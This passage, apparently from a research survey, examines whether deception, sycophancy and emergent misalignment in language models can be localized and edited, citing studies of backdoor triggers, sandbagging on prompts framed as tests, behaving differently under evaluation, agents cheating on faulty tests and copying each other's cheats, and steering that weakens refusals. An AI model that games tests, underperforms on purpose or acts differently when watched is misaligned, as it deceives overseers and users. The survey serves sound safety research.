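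By this definition, the system in Soares's story may not be deceiving anyone strategically. Its goal is to avoid a delay, and it need not aim to make the operators believe anything false. Its behavior would be no less dangerous, so a detector for strategic deception could work perfectly and still miss the problem that concerns Soares. A system that did meet the definition would need some state that directed it toward causing a false belief in another party, and researchers could look for that state. But Berger defines these states by what they do, so the definition doesn't require them to be compact.

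One way to identify such a system is to change what the other party knows. A poker player has no reason to bluff an opponent who has seen the cards, but a bluff that was only a conditioned response would probably continue. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two families of models in guessing games and stock-trading scenarios. Some behavior that looked deceptive occurred without the mechanism that would have made it deceptive. Other interventions showed that the recipient's knowledge could affect a model's preference for deceiving.

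Cases of the latter kind would allow a fairer test of the composition argument. Researchers could look for a signal that distinguishes them, delete it, and see whether the model still deceived in new situations where it stood to gain. They would also have to check that the model could still plan and work out what other people believe. If the deception stopped and these skills remained, the inclination to deceive would depend on a compact signal, even though the skill did not. If the model found another way to deceive, Soares's argument would look much stronger.

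## Behaviors that depend on context, and edits that do not

Whether a model deceives, flatters or refuses depends on the situation, so the same model may tell one user the truth and mislead another. Most of the edits described so far are context-free, meaning that they apply one fixed operation to every input, such as adding the same vector at every token or deleting the same direction. If a disposition is a context-conditional policy, which is a function from situations to actions, a context-free edit may stop the unwanted action but also change what the model does in other situations.

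### Two conditions and one deletion

Suppose a model misleads a user only when it has an incentive to do so (x₁ = 1) and the user cannot check the answer (x₂ = 1). Both variables are otherwise 0, and the model misleads when

x₁ + x₂ > 1.5

The model also shows its working whenever x₂ = 1, because users who cannot check an answer benefit from seeing the steps. If an engineer deletes x₂, setting it to 0 for every input, the sum never exceeds 1, so the model stops misleading people but also stops showing its working. The engineer can do better if the network computes a separate signal that both conditions hold and uses it only for misleading people.

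| Incentive (x₁) | User cannot check (x₂) | Original model | x₂ deleted | "Both hold" signal deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 1 | 0 | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 0 | 1 | Shows working | Neither | Shows working |
| 1 | 1 | Misleads and shows working | Neither | Shows working |

The network may have no signal that represents the combination of conditions. Each condition could add 1 to the score of a false answer, say "yes", while the true answer "no" has a score of 1.5. When both conditions are present, "yes" scores 2 and wins, so the model misleads in the same situations as a network with the signal. An engineer who deleted the direction for "yes" would also stop the model from saying "yes" when that was true. The argument that deception consists only of general skills describes a network without the signal, so it matters whether real networks compute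 one.

### Conditions that researchers trained in

Some networks do compute something like a condition for when to show a behavior. The evidence comes largely from backdoors, which are behaviors that someone has trained a model to show only when its input contains a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example of conditional sycophancy, in which the model corrects a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, but agrees if the question begins with "Quartz ledger".

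Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues traced a harmless backdoor in Gaperon-8B in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). The model's developers had trained it to switch from English to French after three Latin words. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered information about the words at the last token, and no single head contributed more than about 3% of the effect. Five of the six word orders worked at least 96% of the time, while the reversed order worked 69.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that the heads add up a contribution from each word, much as x₁ and x₂ add up in the example. The combined signal then passed through the middle layers in a form that probes for French did not detect, until the last MLP layer turned it into French.

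Corrupting the activations at that token stopped the switch but also damaged other abilities, as expected, since everything the model uses to predict the next token passes through there. A narrower intervention may be possible. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), ablating selected sparse autoencoder features suppressed the triggered language switch, and activating features associated with the trigger could make a model switch languages even when the trigger was absent.

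A behavior that appears only after a specific trigger can still rely on components the model uses without it. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for a backdoor trigger with the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German. Across three model sizes, three to six heads appeared in both lists, far more than chance would predict. Silencing the shared heads made German text harder for the model to predict with or without the trigger, but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. To remove the backdoor, an engineer would do better to delete the signal for the trigger than the heads that produce the language.

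A behavior can also depend on a broader condition than a fixed phrase. In *Routing Subspaces*, an anonymous 2026 manuscript, researchers fine-tuned models to behave differently when a prompt was framed as a test than when it was framed as ordinary use. For example, some models answered science questions badly only when the prompt called them a capability test. To find where training had installed this distinction, the researchers copied attention outputs from the original model into the fine-tuned one. In Gemma-2-2B, copying the outputs of any single layer restored at most about a third of the lost accuracy, but copying those of layers 14 to 17 together restored 94%.

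The researchers then computed the direction between the mean activations for the two framings and deleted or reversed each activation's component along it. In Gemma-2-2B, this raised accuracy on prompts framed as tests from 16.3% to 46.0%, while accuracy in ordinary use barely changed. Editing along random directions or at other layers did not have this effect. The direction was nearly at right angles to the one that separated the same prompts before fine-tuning, so training had apparently added a new signal, which an engineer could delete without removing the model's older ability to tell the framings apart.

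Across four models and three behaviors, reversing the direction substantially narrowed the gap between framings in 10 of 12 cases. Both failures involved sycophancy. In Llama-3-8B, the gap stayed at 62.5 percentage points, which may mean that the distinction was encoded in several directions or outside the chosen layers.

These experiments show that training can produce a compact signal for a condition, but the researchers chose the condition and provided many examples that differed mainly in whether it was met. A condition that a model picks up from ordinary training may be less distinct. Training may also not need to add a signal, since in the risk experiment by Wang, Engels and colleagues, the model's existing attention distinguished prompts that contained the trigger.

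It can also be hard to tell which condition triggers a behavior. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li et al., 2026) examines models that behave differently when they appear to be under evaluation. Such a model might be hiding its goals or giving researchers the behavior they seem to expect. In gpt-oss-20b, sparse autoencoder features related to ratings were more active when the conversation was described as monitored, while features related to getting caught were active either way. Baek and colleagues conclude that current probes and steering cannot separate the two explanations. An engineer could therefore find a signal that predicts the behavior and still misjudge which other situations would trigger it.

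### Misalignment that appears only under a cue

An engineer may also wrongly conclude that a model lacks a behavior that appears only under certain conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of preventing emergent misalignment, including mixing bad training data with good data and retraining on good data afterwards. The models then gave few or no misaligned answers to standard questions, but misaligned answers returned when the researchers added a cue that resembled the bad data.

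| Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good chat | Instruction to format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | The same formatting instruction | Near 0% | 0.41% |
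| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Question presented as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The fishing question produced the highest rate among the three maritime questions the researchers highlight. Retraining on 10,000 good examples removed most of the misalignment even under the cue, so the problem is much more serious with mixed data than with this much retraining. GPT-4o trained on code for teaching gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time under a similar cue.

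The cues that trigger a behavior are sometimes unexpected. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They hoped that this instruction would account for the odd answers and keep the persona from appearing in other contexts. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the training prompt, they almost always did, and they also did so at substantial rates when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. The learned condition seems to have depended partly on the prompt's wording, regardless of its meaning.

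Similar internal representations could explain such mistakes. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes behavior that is appropriate in the context where it was trained but harmful in a similar one. Before training, the model's activations were very similar for requests from the two contexts. Training shifted both sets of activations in nearly the same direction and activated a feature for misalignment in the context where the behavior was harmful.

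Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for "conditional personas", in which a small cue changes the character that a model plays. This complicates the search for a persona direction, because if a model gives no misaligned answers to standard questions, a researcher who uses only those questions has no misaligned answers to average over. Testing an edit only on standard questions is equally risky, because the behavior may return under an untested prompt.

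### Cheating that spreads between agents

The behavior of other AI systems can be a cue too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

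Among agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of those working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted and 4% of those that saw only honest work. The weights were the same in every case, but the rate of cheating depended heavily on context, so it would be misleading to say that the model simply has or lacks a disposition to cheat.

An agent might treat an accepted cheat as permission, or it might learn from the cheat how to pass. Some results favor the first explanation. With no cheat in view, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that did not read this. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. But 68% is still high, and most agents copied cheats labeled as rejected, so seeing how to cheat probably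 mattered too.

The agents' behavior also depended on combinations of conditions. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one labeled as accepted.

Vaid used a probe to look for a representation of permission in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, scaling it so that working alone scored 0 and explicit permission to cheat scored 1. The average score was 0.49 when the model was shown a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 when it was shown the same cheat without a label. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the probe shows only that the activations contain information about permission. If the signal does cause cheating, it resembles x₂ in the example, because following legitimate instructions also requires recognizing permission.

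The effect lasted within a conversation. On a new problem with no teammates' work in view, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Cheating also spread between neighbors in networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

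This condition affects only some models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the experiments used programming problems with this kind of fault, so the rates may be quite different for other work.

A Google DeepMind experiment produced a similar spread, though no one had planted a cheat. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), one agent found a flaw in an automatic grader for mathematical proofs, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the method. But 24% of the agents refused to cheat and took actions such as alerting others.

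Observed cases like this one can exaggerate how much agents influence each other. In another incident, agents shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments largely avoid this problem because he controlled what each agent saw.

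### Why steering works unevenly

If behavior depends this much on context, a fixed steering vector should affect some inputs more than others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and two chat models. For each question, they measured how stronger steering changed the difference between the score of the answer that showed the behavior and the score of the other answer. The effect varied widely across questions for every behavior. For several behaviors, steering shifted this difference in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions.

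A simple threshold would not produce this result. In the two-condition example, adding 0.6 to the sum makes the model mislead when only one condition holds and changes nothing when neither or both do. But the sum rises by 0.6 in every case, and Tan and colleagues measured scores, not final choices. Either later layers responded differently to the same vector, or the vector represented something besides the behavior. They found evidence that irrelevant features mattered. Steering often worked better when the intended answer had one label, "A" or "B", than when it had the other, even though they had balanced the labels in the data used to compute the vectors.

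In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied what predicts whether steering works, using 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples with and without the behavior pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations separated clearly along the steering vector. Braun concludes that a single direction approximates some behaviors poorly. This would be expected if a behavior had different causes in different contexts, but noisy examples could have the same effect.

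Other evaluations have also found limits to steering:

- Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models and found that many models did not improve and some got worse.
- *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering could match prompting for broad traits but fell well behind for more specific ones.
- *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured 990 changes in behaviors that researchers had not meant to steer. Of these, 515 were harmful and 343 beneficial, but the harmful ones accounted for 84.3% of the total when larger changes counted for more.

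These failures of control do not prove that the behaviors lack a location. A vector can fail because researchers estimated it badly or added it at the wrong layer.

### Steering with a detector

One remedy is to apply the vector only when the condition for the behavior holds. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors, a condition vector c that detects a kind of request and a behavior vector v that causes refusal. If c has length 1, the basic rule is

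h′ = h + αv if |c·h| / ‖h‖ > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

The fraction measures how closely the activation h lines up with c, and θ is a threshold. For h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the fraction is 3/5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would switch the steering on. In some layers, the steering has to switch on when the fraction is below the threshold instead. The researchers search for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separate the training examples.

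| Refusal rate before and after conditional steering | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Without the detector, the same behavior vector made models refuse harmless requests as well. Lee and colleagues could combine detectors, for example to refuse requests that involved either hate speech or legal opinions. They could make a model refuse everything outside one subject by reversing the comparison. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which were harder to distinguish from other subjects.

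In this method, the behavior vector is only part of the policy, since an engineer has to supply the condition separately. But the detector is only one vector and a threshold, so a compact signal was enough to detect the condition in these cases. Earlier layers still have to compute that signal, as with the refusal direction. The conditions were also subjects that were fairly easy to recognize, whereas a model might have to infer from a long conversation that a user cannot check its answer.

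Conditional steering can reduce side effects without eliminating them. In the two-condition example, an engineer could delete x₂ only when x₁ = 1. If the model had an incentive to mislead users who could not check its answers, it would then stop showing them its working, which is when they would need it most. It would still show them its working otherwise.

A detector that is either on or off may also be too crude. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that the strength of a prompt's effect on activations varies from token to token, which ordinary steering does not reproduce. Estimating that strength from the activations made steering more effective. Prompting still worked better for complex instructions, whose effects a single direction could not capture.

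### Facts are conditional too

One might reply that none of this distinguishes dispositions from facts, because factual recall is also a conditional policy. A model that can recall that the Colosseum is in Italy does so only when the context makes it relevant.

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that even factual recall resembles the two-condition example. The paper studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. Some attention heads read the subject and raised the scores of related words, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read the relation and raised the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain. If each group adds 1 to every word it favors, Italy scores 2, while Rome and Spain each score 1. The model can then answer correctly even if no single head represents the combination of the Colosseum and its country.

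The attention heads that read the subject also acted when their information was irrelevant. For example, one raised the score of "basketball" when the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Deleting such a head would affect many facts, much as deleting x₂ affects more than deception. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes recall as a combination of several additive mechanisms.

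The reply refutes the claim that conditional behavior cannot be localized. It also helps explain why edits to facts can be precise. A ROME edit works much like conditional steering, because it has a large effect only on inputs that resemble the edited subject's key. An edit to a disposition could work the same way if the model had a suitable key for the condition that triggers the disposition.

A trigger phrase can serve as such a key for a backdoor, and researchers have found workable keys for test framings and broad categories of request. It is much less clear that a model has a key for a condition such as "the user cannot check this answer". That condition may depend on many details of a conversation, and it may also matter for many honest purposes.

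## Removing a behavior, suppressing it, and what is lost with it

Even an edit that acts only under the right condition can suppress a behavior without removing it. Suppression and removal look alike until someone changes the prompt, the activations or the weights.

### Tests for removal

In a push test, researchers steer an edited model toward a behavior more and more strongly to measure how much steering brings it back. Suppose a model flatters whenever its activation along one direction, s, exceeds 1, and s is 1.5 for a certain prompt. An edit that subtracts 1 from s stops the flattery, but adding 0.6 restores it. If the edit instead cuts the connection between s and the reply, increasing s won't restore the flattery. Strong steering can also cause bad behavior in a model that never showed any, so researchers have to compare the edited model with an unedited one.

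A relearning test measures how much retraining it takes to restore a removed behavior. If the edited model needs far fewer examples than a model that never had the behavior, part of the mechanism probably survived. Without this comparison, fast relearning is weak evidence, because even a rank-one adapter can misalign an ordinary chat model.

A prompt test involves prompting the edited model in different contexts to see whether the behavior returns. If it returns in any of them, the edit only suppressed it, but failing to bring it back doesn't prove that it is gone, however many contexts are tried.

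### A subspace extracted before the bad training

Nadaf applied a push test and a prompt test to emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any misaligned fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted a persona subspace from the model. The model wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt and then read it twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the writer as carefully cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the prompts.

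Twelve pairs of prompts in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code) gave one four-dimensional subspace per field, in a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions. Nadaf compared the subspaces using

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

where the θs are the angles between two subspaces. The average overlap was 0.513, compared with 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, for random subspaces. The four fields therefore shared much of their structure, and about 82% of the shared part lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

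The link between narrow data and broad misbehavior also seemed to exist before training. The first training step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code framed as teaching material. The difference was about 7% of the effect the two had in common, and after 375 steps it did not appear in the answers the models gave.

### Deleting the subspace during training and afterwards

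Nadaf next fine-tuned the model on narrow bad data while deleting the persona subspace from its activations at three layers. Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Deleting the subspace throughout training reduced this rate to zero, while deleting a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. The random subspace probably carried much less of the model's activity, so this control does not rule out that deleting any heavily used subspace would reduce misalignment. The persona subspace also overlapped with the model's Assistant direction, but the rate was still zero when Nadaf did not delete that direction.

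Adding the subspace to the original model, which had no bad training, produced misalignment that grew with the dose, from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of answers. At least 98% of the replies remained coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length did not increase misalignment.

The subspace was necessary for the misalignment to form but only partly necessary for the model to express it afterward. Deleting the subspace while the trained model wrote its answers removed only 36% of the misalignment. The model may have learned other ways to produce the behavior during training, or deleting the subspace at three layers may not fully block its effect.

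In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) provide a partial check on other Qwen2.5 models. They trained all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter version on bad medical advice, then deleted that model's own persona direction as it answered. Misalignment fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while deleting a random direction had no effect. They also built a persona vector without using any misaligned model. Adding it to the original chat model made 11.5% of its answers misaligned, but deleting it from the misaligned model did not reduce misalignment. The vector was therefore sufficient to cause misalignment but not necessary for it.

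Intervening on a persona direction during training can also backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed multiple of the direction throughout training on medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Preventative steering does the opposite, adding the direction during training. Subtracting the direction presumably makes the weights change more to compensate, and the excess remains when the subtraction stops. Deletion differs because it keeps the activations' component along the direction at zero, however the weights change.

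### Why the weight edits failed

Deleting the subspace from the training updates, instead of from the activations, barely affected misalignment. When Nadaf kept training from changing the output of the matrices that write to the residual stream along the subspace, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without this restriction.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. If a matrix W receives the input x, the part of its output along a direction u is

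u·(Wx) = (uᵀW)·x

The restriction keeps uᵀW fixed, but the input x can still change. If uᵀW is (0.5, 0) and training elsewhere changes x from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the output along u rises from 0.5 to 1.5 even though uᵀW is unchanged. Deleting u from the activations prevents changes in either W or x from affecting the output along u at that point in the network.

Nadaf also tried three edits to finished weights, all of which used the operation

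W′ = (I − UUᵀ)W

or applied the same projection to a weight update. The columns of U span the directions to delete.

Nadaf tried to separate misalignment from the ability to portray a bad character. He or she found a direction for misalignment that barely overlapped with the directions for portraying a bad character, and deleted it from the original model. The model's preference for bad-character text fell by more than its preference for misaligned answers, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Another edit subtracted the persona component, which made up only 0.3% of each weight update, from the updates of three misaligned models. This did not selectively reduce misalignment.

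The third edit deleted the subspace from six matrices in the original model, and Nadaf ran a push test on the edited model. The test measured the margin, which is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. Nadaf counted misalignment as having returned when the average margin rose 4 nats above its starting point, which multiplies the ratio of the misaligned answer's probability to the aligned answer's by about 55.

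| Model and direction of the push | Rise in margin per unit of push | Push at which misalignment returned |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, original direction | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited model, original direction | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited model, newly extracted direction | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited model, random direction | 1.1 | Never |

The edit does not seem to have removed the disposition, because the edited model needed no stronger push than before and responded no less to the same one. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what he found lay inside the subspace he had just cleared.

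The model was not retrained, so the disposition had not regrown. The six matrices belong to three of the model's 48 layers, and other layers could still write to the cleared subspace. Arditi and colleagues had deleted the refusal direction at every layer to prevent this. A few local deletions therefore do not remove the disposition, but a more thorough edit might.

The prompt test was inconclusive. A prompt that made bad behavior seem expected raised the edited model's margin, but the paper's main text and appendix disagree on whether the rise was large enough to count as a return of the behavior. The tests of the weight edits compared the probabilities of prepared answers instead of having the models write their own, and none of the edits was tested for relearning.

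### The weights that training does use

The fine-tuned models' weight updates were concentrated elsewhere. Nadaf derived eight output directions, which he calls the write core, from three published misaligned models. About 17% of a new fine-tuning update lay in this core, compared with 0.16% for a random subspace of the same size. He never tried deleting the core from a finished model, so the failed edits are little evidence of whether that would work.

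He did measure how sensitive the original model is to changes there. Near a minimum, the loss rises roughly as

ΔL = c|ε|ᵖ

where ε is how far the weights move along a direction. If p were 4, small changes would cost the model almost nothing, which could explain why training drifts into misalignment so easily. But p was 2.001, as for random directions. The curvature c, summed over the core, was 6.9 times that of a random core, so these are directions in which the model is unusually sensitive. This may not be specific to misalignment, since Nadaf did not measure the curvature of a core taken from harmless fine-tuning.

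Preventing training from writing to the core reduced misalignment only slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9% of answers. It reduced the model's willingness to write villains' dialogue, explain malware and produce similar text on request much more. The margin for such text over a refusal fell from 9.31 nats to 3.50, compared with 9.56 when a random core was blocked.

Nadaf describes this as a loss of the capacity to depict a bad character. The in-character text was about 11,000 times as probable as the refusal at a margin of 9.31 nats, and about 33 times as probable at 3.50. It therefore remained more probable on average, and some of the drop may come from a greater tendency to refuse rather than a lost ability. The two outcomes are also hard to separate because both measures count text by a bad author as the positive case.

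Deleting the persona subspace from the activations during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior in its training data, which fell from 90.2% of relevant answers to zero. Losing bad advice does no harm, but the result suggests that the deletion prevented the model from learning to be a bad advisor of any kind. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on selected features had preserved the narrow behavior almost entirely, so losing it is not inevitable. Nadaf did not test the model's general abilities after the deletion.

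All of these findings come from one model trained with low-rank adapters. The training method matters: Drake and Eberstadt found that after training on insecure code, 3.4% of their larger model's answers were misaligned when they used adapters, but only 0.3% when they trained every weight.

### Subtracting traits from the weights

Other weight edits seem far more successful. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, convert a steering vector into a permanent change to the weights without any training. For a matrix W with main input directions vᵢ of strength σᵢ, and an average input μ, the change is

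ΔW = s gᵀ, where g = Σ sign(μ·vᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ

and s is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The signs ensure that g·μ is never negative. With strengths 3 and 1, and an average input of (−1, 2) along the two directions, g is (−3, 1) and g·μ is 5. Adding ΔW therefore pushes the output for a typical input toward the trait, and subtracting it pushes the output away.

The researchers subtracted such changes from the attention layers of two models, then used system prompts to instruct the models to display the trait. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 100. The researchers also tested the edited models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

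| Before and after subtraction | Trait score | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, evil | 95.4 → 0.5 | 68.3 → 68.3 | 77.1 → 76.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 97.5 → 1.9 | 68.3 → 68.5 | 77.1 → 78.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 92.1 → 14.6 | 68.3 → 68.4 | 77.1 → 77.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, evil | 69.9 → 0.2 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 78.5 → 77.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hallucination | 79.9 → 0.1 | 71.8 → 69.7 | 78.5 → 72.6 |
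| Qwen 2.5 7B, sycophancy | 64.7 → 3.1 | 71.8 → 71.7 | 78.5 → 78.7 |

These results are consistent with Nadaf's. His edits deleted a few matrices' contributions to a subspace, but other layers could still write to it. Subtracting ΔW adds an opposing push that can outweigh what those layers write. Because the subtraction deletes nothing, the mechanism that produces the trait may still be intact. The main experiments did not measure how strong a push back toward the trait, or how much retraining, would restore it.

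The edit against sycophancy nearly stopped Llama from acting sycophantic when system prompts instructed it to, but it left most of the model's sycophancy in place on multiple-choice questions that revealed the user's opinion. On those questions, asked without the system prompts, the edit lowered sycophancy only from 95.3% to 92.1% for natural language processing, from 91.2% to 88.2% for philosophy and from 83.5% to 75.3% for politics.

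The edits were also not specific to one trait. In Qwen, the edit against hallucination lowered the score for evil from 69.9 to 0.02, further than the edit against evil did. This may be because the edit against hallucination made the model less responsive to instructions to play a character. Such a loss would resemble the one Nadaf reported, and it would not show up in MMLU or GSM8K scores.

### What benchmarks can miss

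If deception consists of general skills, removing it should damage skills such as planning and judging what other people believe. Stable scores on MMLU and GSM8K are only weak evidence against such damage, because a model can answer multiple-choice questions and solve arithmetic word problems without keeping track of what someone else knows or following a plan for hours. The traits in these experiments were also not strategic deception, so the edits may not have affected the relevant skills.

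MMLU can detect some of this damage. When Wu and colleagues changed the weights most important for theory of mind, most of their models also did worse on MMLU. But a benchmark can easily miss a loss. Contrastive weight steering, one of the methods that Perin and colleagues used for comparison, lowered Llama's MMLU score only from 68.3 to 64.2, while its GSM8K score fell from 77.1 to 0.3.

Steering can make a model's replies incoherent without clearly changing its MMLU score. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered two models toward and away from six personas, including evil, humorous and helpless ones. For every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even when the steering was strong enough to make the replies incoherent. Scores on an instruction-following test fell modestly, but only after the replies had become incoherent.

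The researchers suspected that steering the residual stream disturbs too much unrelated information, so they looked for the attention heads from which the personas came. They scored each head i in a layer by

scoreᵢ = dᵢ · (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

where dᵢ is the difference the persona makes to what that head writes. The same three heads, all in one layer, ranked highest for all six personas in Qwen2.5-7B, and another three did so in Llama-3.1-8B. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. Steering only these heads gave the best balance between controlling the persona and keeping the text coherent in 20 of 24 comparisons.

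In Qwen, zeroing the output of these heads and of high-scoring heads in two other layers sharply reduced how strongly the model displayed the persona its system prompt called for, while zeroing random heads did not. Coherence and MMLU scores remained stable, so an engineer could apparently delete this small group of heads with little harm to the model's general abilities. But the same heads serve all the personas, so deleting them to stop cruelty would also remove much of the model's ability to be humorous when asked. Larger models had such heads in several layers, so the mechanism may become less compact as models grow.

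### Side effects on refusal

Steering can also make a model less safe. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models along directions for traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as self-awareness and openness. They then made harmful requests, with and without simple tricks for getting around refusals. Depending on the trait, steering raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

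In five of the six models, the effect depended closely on the angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made harmful requests more successful. Deleting the refusal direction from the steering vectors typically reduced the effect by only 15% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers turn what remains of the vector back into a signal about refusal.

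A follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), used an optimizer to find a better direction to delete. The optimizer searched for the direction whose deletion best preserved refusal of harmful requests. The search required that the vector keep most of its intended effect and that the model refuse no more harmless requests than before. The table gives averages over three steered behaviors and seven ways of making the requests.

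| Harmful requests that succeeded | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction deleted from vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction deleted from vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept on average between 88% and 113% of their intended effect, so most of the damage to safety could be removed without losing much of that effect. They still changed safety, making both Qwen models more resistant to harmful requests than they were without steering. The result also concerns vectors that an engineer adds to a model, and correcting a vector is easier than separating two behaviors that share the model's own weights.

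The separation depended on the constraints. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints for one behavior in Llama, the optimizer found a direction, and deleting that direction kept harmful requests from succeeding but also raised false refusals by 50 percentage points and reversed the intended effect of the steering. The constraints protected the two things they measured, which did not include planning or judging what other people believe.

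## Training a behavior into a chosen part of the network

An engineer who cannot find where a trained network stores a behavior may still be able to choose the location before training. A behavior is localized if an ordinary network stores it in some small part, and localizable if training can put it in a part chosen beforehand. Training a behavior into a chosen part does not show where an ordinary network would store it.

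Cloud and colleagues showed that training can localize information that a network would not naturally localize. They used a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. A network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 can also reconstruct 5 to 9, so the two groups ordinarily share features. By controlling which of the 32 numbers each digit could affect during training, and penalizing large values, the researchers made the first 16 encode 0 to 4 and the last 16 encode 5 to 9. A second decoder that received only the last 16 numbers produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, which suggests that those numbers held little information for telling these digits apart.

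### Gradient routing

The method behind this result is gradient routing. For each training example, ordinary training computes a gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, gradient routing adds a mask m to this step:

w ← w − η × m × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step, and m is usually 1 or 0, depending on both the weight and the example. To remove an unwanted ability, Cloud and colleagues use three steps:

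1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the network's layers.
2. Route: train on all the data, but let examples labeled as unwanted change mainly the new neurons. Every neuron still helps to compute the output.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then briefly retrain on harmless data to repair any damage.

Gradient routing is most useful when some unwanted examples are unlabeled, because what the network learns from them tends to end up in the chosen part too. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. If every unwanted example were labeled, the engineer could leave them all out of the training data.

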